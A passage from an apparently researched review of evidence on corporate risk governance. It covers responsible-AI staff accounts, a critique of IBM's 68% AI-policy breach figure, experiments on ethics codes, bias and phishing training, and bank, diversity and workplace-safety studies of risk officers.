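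These people could judge risks well enough, but nobody with power at work asked for their judgement. Most of their complaints were about technical and commercial risk rather than ethics. If anything, this strengthens the point, because executives who ignore a warning that a product won't work are unlikely to listen to one about harm to people who aren't customers.

The complaint about authority is old. Deng and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2021 by Rakova and colleagues, in which responsible-AI jobs were insecure and staff said their companies had no coherent policy. More recent research describes review boards in which people from several departments, and perhaps outsiders, would examine risky systems. Such boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a fixed place in product development.

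These three sources are not fully independent. Three researchers worked on both the study of indifferent data scientists and the review of 161 studies, and one member of the review team helped run the workshops. The sources' agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

### When staff say that risk work has an effect

Employees rarely describe a risk lead stopping a release. They more often describe what persuaded a company to fund risk work or take it seriously, which does not necessarily change its decisions. Still, their accounts suggest some conditions under which companies are more likely to listen to a warning.

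Timing is probably the easiest to arrange. Deng and colleagues describe leaving the work until just before or after deployment as a typical way for it to fail. By then, a team has spent its budget and told people when to expect the product, so changing course is difficult. In the workshops, staff judged six ideas before anyone had built them and rejected two without much argument. For a company that trains large models, the equivalent would be to raise the question before a training run rather than before a release.

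Risk work also lasts longer when it is part of a step the team already has to complete, such as a product review or launch approval. Teams that are running late drop separate procedures first. But adding a form to the launch process only guarantees that somebody fills it in, as the data scientists with the unused templates showed. Someone who understands the answers also has to read them and be able to send the team back.

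Employees say that a reason from outside the company helps a great deal in winning support for risk work. In two of the reviewed studies, work on making AI systems explainable gained support after customers asked for it. Staff also often cite regulation, including laws that haven't taken effect yet. This works especially well in companies that already have a legal or compliance department, because managers there are used to spending money to address legal risks.

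Staff who can't cite customer demand or a legal requirement often argue that responsible AI will benefit the company in the long run by protecting its reputation. This is one of their main strategies, but many doubt that it achieves much. They report that it tends to produce superficial changes, and that companies adopt only the practices that suit the business.

If these accounts are right, much of a risk lead's influence comes from outside the company, which is a problem for the most severe risks. Customers can refuse to buy a system that isn't explainable, but they can't easily check whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the possible victims aren't customers. Those victims are like the teachers in the workshop, except that no researcher puts their interests on the rating sheet. For these risks, regulation seems a more promising source of support than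 customer demand.

All of this evidence depends on employees judging correctly why a decision changed. A risk specialist may honestly overestimate her own influence. Interviewers also seldom hear from the executive who made the decision, or from people who resigned because nobody listened to them.

### Where the 68% figure comes from

Surveys of companies seem to offer firmer evidence, because they cover hundreds of organisations and ask about actual incidents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi wrote in *Governing at Machine Speed* (September 2026) that 68% of breached organisations had "no AI governance policy at all". They used this figure to argue that companies need software that enforces AI rules automatically.

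The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data, and IBM sponsored, analysed and published the study. IBM (2026) announced that it covered 602 organisations worldwide that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sells the kind of security products that the results favour. This may well affect which results it chose to emphasise, though it is no reason to think the numbers are false.

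"At all" is wrong because the 68% combines the 35% of organisations that had no policy with the 33% that were still developing one, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). The year before, the total was 63%, with 41% having no policy and 22% developing one. The total rose by five percentage points because more organisations had started developing a policy, while the share with none fell by six points. The rise therefore doesn't show that companies were becoming more careless.

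People repeating the figure also differ on which organisations it covers. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the 68% only to organisations that had an AI-related incident, while both ComplexDiscovery and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi apply it to all the breached organisations. The difference matters because only 21% of the sample reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 43% reported incidents involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the company's approval. Many of the remaining breaches may have had nothing to do with the company's own use of AI, in which case an AI policy could hardly have prevented them.

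Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also cite a survey in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to one person, typically the chief information officer. They add that this person often can't halt a deployment. This would fit the interviews closely, but given what happened to IBM's figure, it would be sensible to check the original survey before relying on it.

### Why the figure says little about whether policies help

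Every organisation in the sample for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) had suffered a breach, so the 68% cannot show whether having an AI policy makes a breach less likely. That would also require knowing how many organisations without a breach lack a policy. The report nevertheless described ungoverned AI systems as "more likely to be breached", which encouraged readers to infer that companies without a policy suffer more breaches.

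A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing number. Of 1,000 firms, 100 suffered a breach last year. As in IBM's sample, 68 of those 100 had no finished policy and 32 had one. If half of the other 900 firms also had no policy, there would be 518 firms without a policy and 482 with one. The breach rate would then be 13.1% (68 of 518) for firms without a policy, about twice the 6.6% (32 of 482) for firms with one.

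But suppose instead that 80% of the 900 firms without a breach have no policy. Then 68 of the 788 firms without a policy were breached (8.6%), compared with 32 of the 212 firms with one (15.1%). The firms with a policy now look worse, although the data on the 100 breached firms are the same.

| Unbreached firms without a policy | Breach rate without a policy | Breach rate with a policy |
|---|---|---|
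| 50% | 68 of 518 (13.1%) | 32 of 482 (6.6%) |
| 68% | 68 of 680 (10%) | 32 of 320 (10%) |
| 80% | 68 of 788 (8.6%) | 32 of 212 (15.1%) |

If u is the share of unbreached firms without a policy, the two rates are:

breach rate without a policy = 68 / (68 + 900u)

breach rate with a policy = 32 / (32 + 900(1 − u))

Firms with and without a policy have the same breach rate when 68% of all firms lack one (u = 0.68). If u is lower, firms without a policy have the higher breach rate, and if u is higher, they have the lower rate. This turning point would be the same if 50 or 300 of the 1,000 firms had suffered a breach, as long as 68% of the breached firms lacked a policy. It does depend on what counts as a policy. If an unfinished policy counts, only 35 of the 100 breached firms lack one, and the turning point falls to 35%.

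A figure from another survey couldn't safely fill the gap, because IBM's sample isn't random. The researchers think it leans towards organisations with mature privacy and security programmes, which are probably more likely than average to have an AI policy. If a survey of ordinary firms found that 80% had no policy, comparing the two results would make policies look harmful, when the difference came only from surveying different kinds of company.

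Even a survey that included unbreached firms would leave other explanations open. Large companies are more likely to have written policies, and they may also attract more attackers and detect more of the attacks. Some companies write their policy because of a breach. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM's commentary on the report, notes that more than half of the organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. If the survey had reached them a year later, some would have appeared as breached companies with good governance. Companies also record only the incidents they find, so one that monitors its staff's use of AI will report more shadow AI than one that doesn't.

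### Comparisons within IBM's sample

One comparison between breached organisations in the sample looks more informative than the 68%. Among those that reported an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, meaning limits on who could use a model and how they had to log in. Among all the breached organisations, 40% had access controls on their AI models and data.

So out of 100 organisations like those in the sample, 21 had an AI-related breach, and only about two of those 21 had proper controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, about two of the 40 organisations with controls (4%) would have had an AI-related breach, compared with 19 of the 60 without (32%). That difference would be large and in the expected direction.

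The questions may not have measured the same thing, since the first was about "proper" controls and the second about having any. A manager whose AI system has just been attacked is also likely to decide that the controls weren't proper. Some of the difference is probably real, because a control that keeps strangers out of a system should prevent some attacks. But such a control is a specific technical measure, and a company could have one without any AI policy, or vice versa.

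IBM's sample is better suited to studying what affects the cost of a breach, because every organisation in it had suffered one. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had average breach costs of $4 million, against $5.93 million for those that used none. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the study didn't account for the overall quality of each organisation's security. A well-run security department may buy these tools and also contain breaches quickly for other reasons. The same problem would affect any comparison of costs between companies with and without an AI policy.

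Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the share of organisations that trained employees on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%, and the share that required strict approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%. Over the same period, the share reporting an attack on an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%. These figures don't establish that weaker governance led to more attacks, because each report covers a different set of organisations and two years are too few to establish a trend. Companies may also have used more AI in the second year, which would give attackers more targets regardless of the companies' rules.

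## Controlled experiments on training and codes of conduct

Careful companies probably do more training, which makes the effect of the training itself hard to isolate. An experiment can isolate it by assigning training at random. If a randomly chosen half of a company's staff take a course, the two halves should contain about equally many careful people.

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a code of ethics, training and written guidance for engineers. Telling people about a risk has usually changed their behaviour very little. Results have been more encouraging when people were given something to use in their work, such as better data or a tool for spotting harms.

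### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from questions developers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only during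 official tests.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. In the emissions dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) chose to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

This experiment was too small to support the claim in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites it as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is almost zero. Given how many professionals took part, the margin of error on the emissions dilemma runs from a 13-point fall in the share willing to cheat to a 24-point rise. A 13-point fall would be a large benefit from a web page. McNamara and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of an influence, and acknowledge that more participants might have revealed one.

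The experiment also made a narrow comparison between a particular code and a general statement, since both groups read that the company cared about ethics. Participants reported what they would do, with no manager waiting for the software and no penalty for ignoring the code. A company that dismissed people for breaking its code might see a different result.

Earlier research on simulated decisions in other fields is more favourable to codes of conduct. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They don't say how many of the six assigned the code at random, so the count is weak evidence that codes work, but it is a reason not to treat their own result as typical.

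Of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, none had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This incidental finding may be more useful to a company than the main result. However, students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. The finding is consistent with the earlier test in which surprising stories led practitioners to list more harms than plain ones did.

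### Reminders, guides and tools for people who build AI

Deng and colleagues found that experiments on AI practitioners are rare. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is one of the most informative, because it measured what engineers built. About 400 machine-learning engineers wrote programs to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

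The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first received training data that misrepresented the population.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the flaw.

They then checked the programs' predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores they knew.

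Most of the bias came from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by making their errors less erratic, so the bias remained. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

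A company that wants less biased software should therefore probably fix its data before it commissions a course. The finding about engineers who understood the paper is weaker than the rest, since they may have been better engineers. Cowgill and colleagues also left the advice optional, and nobody checked whether an engineer had applied the correction before accepting the program. A reviewer at a company could check this.

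Tools and documents can help people notice problems. *Farsight* (2024) reports an experiment with 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing harms an AI email summariser might cause. They then practised on another product, using either a written guide or one of two versions of Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms while someone is designing an AI feature. Finally, they listed harms for an article summariser without help.

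Employees who had used either version of the tool listed significantly more harms at the end than at the start. But this test compared each group with its own earlier performance, so it doesn't show that the tool taught people more than the guide did. The average severity and likelihood of the harms didn't change, though the raters who judged them barely agreed with one another.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked engineers to think aloud while working with unfamiliar data for facial recognition. Some had a datasheet, which explains where a dataset came from and what it contains. These engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. This gives some support to internal rules that require datasheets, provided that the engineers using the data read them.

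### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many companies train all their staff to recognise them, then send fake ones to see who clicks. This makes phishing training the closest well-measured comparison to company-wide training on AI risk.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. The centre randomly divided the employees into five groups and, in 2023, sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. In the control group, clicking the link opened an error page. In the other four, it opened a training page with either general advice or advice about that particular email, presented as text or as an interactive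 exercise.

| Group | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | – |
| General advice, text | 12.2% | 33% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% | 16% |
| Advice on the email, text | 12.0% | 24% |
| Advice on the email, interactive | 12.1% | 24% |

The click rates in the table weight each of the ten emails equally. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance. If 1,000 employees received such an email, about 138 would click without training and about 120 with it, which is some improvement, though an attacker may need only one click.

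The four kinds of training differed by at most 0.3 points, so none was clearly best. Ho and colleagues found a larger difference within the interactive groups, where employees who completed a session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who received the training but didn't finish it. But employees chose whether to finish, so this comparison was not randomized.

Ho and colleagues point out that finishing the text version brought no such benefit, which suggests that finishers weren't simply more careful people. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the interactive version meant answering every question and fewer people did it, so those who finished may have been unusually conscientious.

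Most employees hardly looked at the training, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. The experiment therefore shows the effect of offering training to busy people, as most companies do. It provides much less evidence about what the lesson would achieve if everyone studied it.

Staff also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This part of the study wasn't randomised and had no untrained group, so the similar rates could mean either that the course had no benefit or that its benefit never faded. A lasting benefit seems unlikely, because in the earlier research that Ho and colleagues review, people lost what they had learned within months.

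The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company could therefore lower its click rate by sending phishing emails that are easier to spot. This is a reason to be cautious about *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The entire workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

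### When the course is mandatory

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomised mandatory training at an American financial technology company. Each of the 12,511 employees who completed the experiment received one fake phishing email. Before the email, 6,023 of them watched lectures and took a quiz, and another 6,026 did the same plus interactive exercises. Only 462 received no training before the email, because the company needed most of its staff to take the course for compliance reasons.

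Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because there were so few untrained employees, training could plausibly have done anything from reducing the click rate by two percentage points to raising it by three and a half. The hospital's 1.7-point reduction falls inside that range, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, and the paper's title overstates its findings.

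The comparison between the two courses is much more precise. Employees who did the exercises clicked 10.4% of the time, against 10.6% for those who only had lectures, so the exercises can't have lowered the click rate by much more than a percentage point. Training may have helped more with the most deceptive emails than with the easy ones, but this pattern also depends on the small untrained group.

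*Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster apparently describing an earlier stage of this trial with about 4,000 employees, found that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. The increase was smaller in the full sample, where 9.9% of employees given interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained staff. This relative increase of about 11% wasn't statistically significant.

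Other randomised trials have also found either a slight benefit from training or none. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial of about 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a smaller, later trial by the same team, training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. Much of training's benefit may therefore come from the reminder.

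### From phishing to decisions about models

An employee takes a few seconds to decide whether to click on a phishing link, and there is a right answer. A team may spend weeks judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and sensible people may still disagree. Training could help more with the team's decision, because people have time to use what they learned. On the other hand, no manager wants an employee to click on a phishing link, but a manager may very much want a model released, and none of these experiments included that kind of pressure.

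Average click rates also don't capture the value of a single alert employee. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports. For nine of them, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked, which in a real attack might have given the security team time to block it. Similarly, a risk lead needs only one engineer to notice a dangerous test result and report it. Training that barely changes the average could still be worthwhile if it produces a few alert employees, although the trial didn't find that training made early warnings more likely.

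### No effect, a small effect, or an effect that needs a required action

Training reduced clicks in the hospital experiment, which had by far the best control group of those described here, so the claim that training has no effect is too strong. There is good evidence that its average effect is small for phishing. The same is a reasonable guess for AI risk, but none of these experiments measured whether trained employees made better decisions about releasing a model.

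A third claim is that training works only when it is tied to a required action, such as a check that an engineer must complete before release. The table gives an invented example of how this differs from the claim that training has a small effect. It shows the share of engineers who find and report a hidden fault in a model they review.

| | No required check | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 40% |
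| Training | 21% | 60% |

Training adds one percentage point without the check and 20 points with it. A researcher who tested the training only without the check would conclude that it was nearly useless, and the company might cancel a valuable course. Detecting the difference would require varying both the training and the check, which none of these experiments did.

Some findings weakly support the third claim. Most of the engineers who received optional technical advice ignored it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 phishing campaigns at a university and estimated that clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page made an employee somewhat more likely to click on the next. Pages that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails, and pages with an emotional message, largely eliminated this increase. But the university didn't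 assign the pages at random, and each page went with a different email, so differences between the emails may explain part of the result.

The required action also has to go beyond attending a course. Staff at the financial technology company had to finish their course, but those who took a quiz on it still clicked about as often as untrained colleagues. Ho and colleagues suspect that some employees find ways to complete compulsory courses without paying attention.

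## Statistics from banking, workplace safety and equal employment

The experiments on training and codes did not test the effect of having a risk lead. The best substitute is evidence from fields with many companies, long records and outcomes measured every year. Banks report their losses, and American employers report injuries and the make-up of their workforce. Researchers have used these figures to study whether companies that put someone in charge of a problem handle it better.

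Banking is the closest comparison because many banks already had a chief risk officer when the 2007–2008 financial crisis hit them all at once. Studies of banks give little reason to think that just having a risk officer makes a bank safer. Some evidence suggests that the officer's authority, pay and reporting line matter, but it is weaker than it first appears.

### An index of risk managers' standing

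Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they searched the banks' filings for six things:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent,
- whether that person was an executive officer,
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives,
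- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's,
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance,
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's.

They combined the six items into an index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from the data so they didn't have to decide which item mattered most. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

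Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had less tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. A score one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 was associated with about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with 5% less tail risk when Ellul and Yerramilli compared different banks, and 13% less when they compared each bank with itself in other years. For an average bank, a 13% reduction would mean losing about 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%.

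It is less clear how the stronger banks avoided trouble. At first they seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted more fully for bank size.

In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did, so having one couldn't distinguish the banks that were in deep trouble that year from the others. The officers' status still varied a great deal, and even in 2009 fewer than half the banks had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

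A bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans because it is already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. That looks more like a lasting difference in culture than learning from experience.

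Comparing each bank with itself removes the influence of a culture that never changes, but not of a change in executives' attitudes. Executives who become more cautious might promote the risk officer and sell the bank's riskiest assets in the same year. So Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A change in attitude at one bank shouldn't affect that figure. The results were in the same direction.

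This method works only if the other banks' changes were not linked to the bank's later risk in some other way. They may have been, because a 1999 law let banks into new lines of business and may have affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli believe both that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking and that cautious banks build strong risk functions, and they say the two effects are very difficult to separate.

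### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how a larger group of 372 American banks organised risk management in 2006 with how their shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. Shares in the 47 banks with a risk officer on the executive board lost 38.5% on average, and shares in the other 325 lost 37.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, before or after the researchers accounted for the banks' size, finances and boards.

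The study also had data on whom the risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board had share returns 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. Across the 85 banks, the average loss was 26%, which turned $100 of shares into $74. On these estimates, the $100 would have become about $98 with an officer who reported to the board and $46 with one who reported to the chief executive.

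The reporting line probably does not explain the whole result. Only seven of the banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a couple of unusual banks could have produced much of the result. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not correct for banks choosing their own reporting lines.

The comparison group also makes the result hard to explain. Some of the other 72 banks had no risk officer, and some had one who reported to somebody other than the chief executive, which before the crisis usually meant the chief financial officer. If standing helps, an officer who reports to the chief executive should do better than one who reports a level lower. Aebi and colleagues attribute the result to the conflict between a chief executive who wants growth and a risk officer who wants restraint. But a chief financial officer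 normally reports to the chief executive too, so a risk officer one level lower would still face that conflict.

Their figures also suggest that a board risk committee that seldom meets probably does little. A bank with a dedicated risk committee did 31 points worse than one without, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a result about five points better. By this arithmetic, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year. The average was about four. Only about 20 of the banks had such a committee, so the threshold of seven is too uncertain to base a policy on.

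According to Ellul and Yerramilli, *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found fewer defaults on subprime mortgages at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the pay of the five best-paid executives. A default is a more direct sign of a bad decision than a fall in the share price. Still, a lender that pays its risk manager well may be careful in other ways. It also isn't entirely clear whose pay the study measured, because Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe the measure as one of the chief financial officer's power.

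### Companies that chose to hire a risk officer

Pagach and Warr ran what seems a more direct test by comparing 106 companies before and after each announced that it had hired a risk officer. They treated the hire as a sign that the company was adopting enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together instead of department by department. Some companies' earnings became steadier, but overall little changed across a wide range of financial measures. Pagach and Warr warn that their tests may have been too weak to detect an effect, so the results do not prove that there was no benefit.

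*An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management* found that companies that hire risk officers tend to have more debt, more volatile earnings and worse share performance than other companies. A company was also more likely to appoint one if its chief executive stood to gain personally from a volatile share price, perhaps because the board wanted a check on the chief executive. These findings support the suspicion that companies are often already in trouble when they hire a risk officer.

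Investors don't seem to regard the appointment as good or bad news in itself. *Information Conveyed in Hiring Announcements of Senior Executives* reports that, among non-financial companies, share prices responded better at larger companies and those with volatile earnings, and worse at those with a lot of debt. This suggests that investors expect the benefits to depend on the company, but it doesn't show whether companies actually benefited.

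Appointing a risk officer may even increase risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin noted that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and that the banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared. They argue that the officers favoured derivatives because they had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that the officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The sociologists add that the appointments may also have made other managers feel that the bank had done its duty and could relax, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

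The order of events could be misleading, since a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with larger derivatives businesses. But a risk officer could still plausibly regard unused capacity for risk as waste, and an organisation chart would not show that.

### When the law required a risk officer

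The best evidence on whether having a chief risk officer matters comes from banks that were legally required to have one. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Banks had until 2015 to comply. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law as a natural experiment, with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

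They compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with large banks that already had one. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Suppose, with invented figures, that the typical daily movement fell from 3% to 2% in both groups. The law's requirement would then have had no effect, because the banks that didn't have to appoint anybody had the same fall as those that did.

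Risk fell after the law at the 14 banks that had to create a risk committee, but no more than at the 38 that already had one. Only four banks had to appoint a risk officer, and their risk ended up higher relative to the 19 comparison banks, by about 23% of the typical bank's level. Four banks are too few to show that risk officers increase risk, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. A comparison of banks slightly above and slightly below the $10 billion line also showed no effect of a risk committee.

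The researchers later extended the data to 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives the results of 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of a benefit. The versions overlap heavily, however, so they shouldn't count as 120 separate tests.

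Some features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Risk had risen more at the comparison banks during the crisis, so it had further to fall. Better oversight may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, and these effects would cancel out in the average. The researchers left out banks that failed or were acquired, so the study provides little evidence about the worst outcomes.

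The banks that had to change were those that hadn't already chosen to appoint a risk officer, so they are the most likely to have hired one for show. Balasubramanyan and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether a bank that freely chooses a risk committee becomes safer. They also counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their filings. The average rose from 170 mentions in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but it didn't rise significantly more at the banks that had to change.

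*Risk governance*, a study of banks' response to regulation, is more favourable. It looked at American banks that adopted risk-appetite practices, in which the board decides how much risk the bank will accept, after regulators raised their standards. The banks' headline performance improved significantly. As with the index of standing, the practices may have helped, or better-run banks may have been the ones that adopted them.

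### The record of the three lines model

The three lines model is hard to test in banking because almost every bank now uses it, which leaves hardly any banks without it for comparison. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which Schuett cites, 88% said their organisation had adopted the model, rising to 96% among financial institutions.

The closest thing to a test of the model is a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, which found that those following the practices of the first two lines more closely performed better financially. But profitable companies can afford more risk staff. Profit is also a poor measure of safety, because a company can make money for years from risks that haven't yet gone wrong.

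The record of internal audit, the third line, is somewhat better. Schuett lists studies that link it to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and, for audits of computer systems, better information security. He treats the scandals that the three lines model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it, and its popularity as weak evidence for it. That seems fair, since nobody has a list of the scandals it did prevent, and companies may keep the model simply because they already have it.

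### Making someone responsible for equal employment

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, directly compared making someone responsible for diversity with training people, to see what increased the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Larger American employers must report to the federal government each year how many women and members of minority groups they employ at each level. The researchers combined these reports for 708 private workplaces, from 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each employer had started its diversity programmes.

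Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Gains were broadest when employers made someone responsible for the result, through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or full-time diversity staff. After an employer set up a committee, the odds that a manager belonged to one of the three groups rose by 10% to 30%, depending on the group. Training and evaluations also worked better where someone was responsible.

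That last finding is the best evidence that training needs something else to be effective, which the phishing experiments couldn't test.

The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between employers. As with the banks, it doesn't remove the effect of changes in an employer's priorities. A new chief executive who cares about diversity may set up a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. The employers also had to recall when they had started programmes, sometimes decades earlier.

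Frank Dobbin worked on both this study and the one about derivatives, but their conclusions about putting a specialist in charge are nearly opposite. One plausible reason is that a diversity committee's progress can be counted, and the government collects those figures every year. A bank's risk officer has no such measure and can redefine the job from reducing risk to using it profitably.

### Certified safety systems and injuries

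Workplace safety certification is similar to AI certification, and researchers have tested whether certified workplaces are safer. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used injury records from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare American workplaces with and without certification to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, the standard prescribes management practices rather than specific results. It requires companies to look for hazards, assign responsibilities, train staff and audit themselves, and an outside body checks that they do.

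Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also seems to have reduced their injuries and illnesses by about 20%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose certified workplaces had five injuries a year for every 100 workers before they applied and four afterwards, while uncertified workplaces had six throughout. Certification would have prevented one injury in five. Someone who compared the two groups only after certification would conclude that it prevented one in three, because the certified workplaces were already safer.

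A fifth fewer injuries is a substantial benefit, and the clearest evidence from any of these fields that a management system can reduce harm. But employers record the injuries themselves, and those that want to look safe may discourage staff from reporting minor ones. The result also covers a whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from naming a responsible person and how much from other parts, such as looking for hazards.

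### Does standing matter more than the post?

The bank studies seem to show that a risk officer's standing matters, but that simply having a risk officer doesn't. The table gives the evidence for each part of this claim.

| What the researchers compared | Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer on the executive board, or not | Aebi and colleagues | 47 and 325 | No significant difference in crisis losses |
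| Before and after hiring a risk officer | Pagach and Warr | 106 | Little change |
| Legally required to appoint one, or already had one | Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 4 and 19 | No reduction in risk |
| Higher or lower standing of risk management | Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 | 5–13% less tail risk |
| Officer reports to the board, or not | Aebi and colleagues | 7 and 78 | Share returns 24 points better |

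The claim about the post is better supported than the claim about standing, at least for banks. Three quite different methods showed no clear benefit from the post, and one of them relied on a law that left banks no choice about having it. None had enough statistical power to rule out a small benefit. All the favourable results on standing come from banks that chose how much standing to give their risk officers, so other differences between those banks could explain the results.

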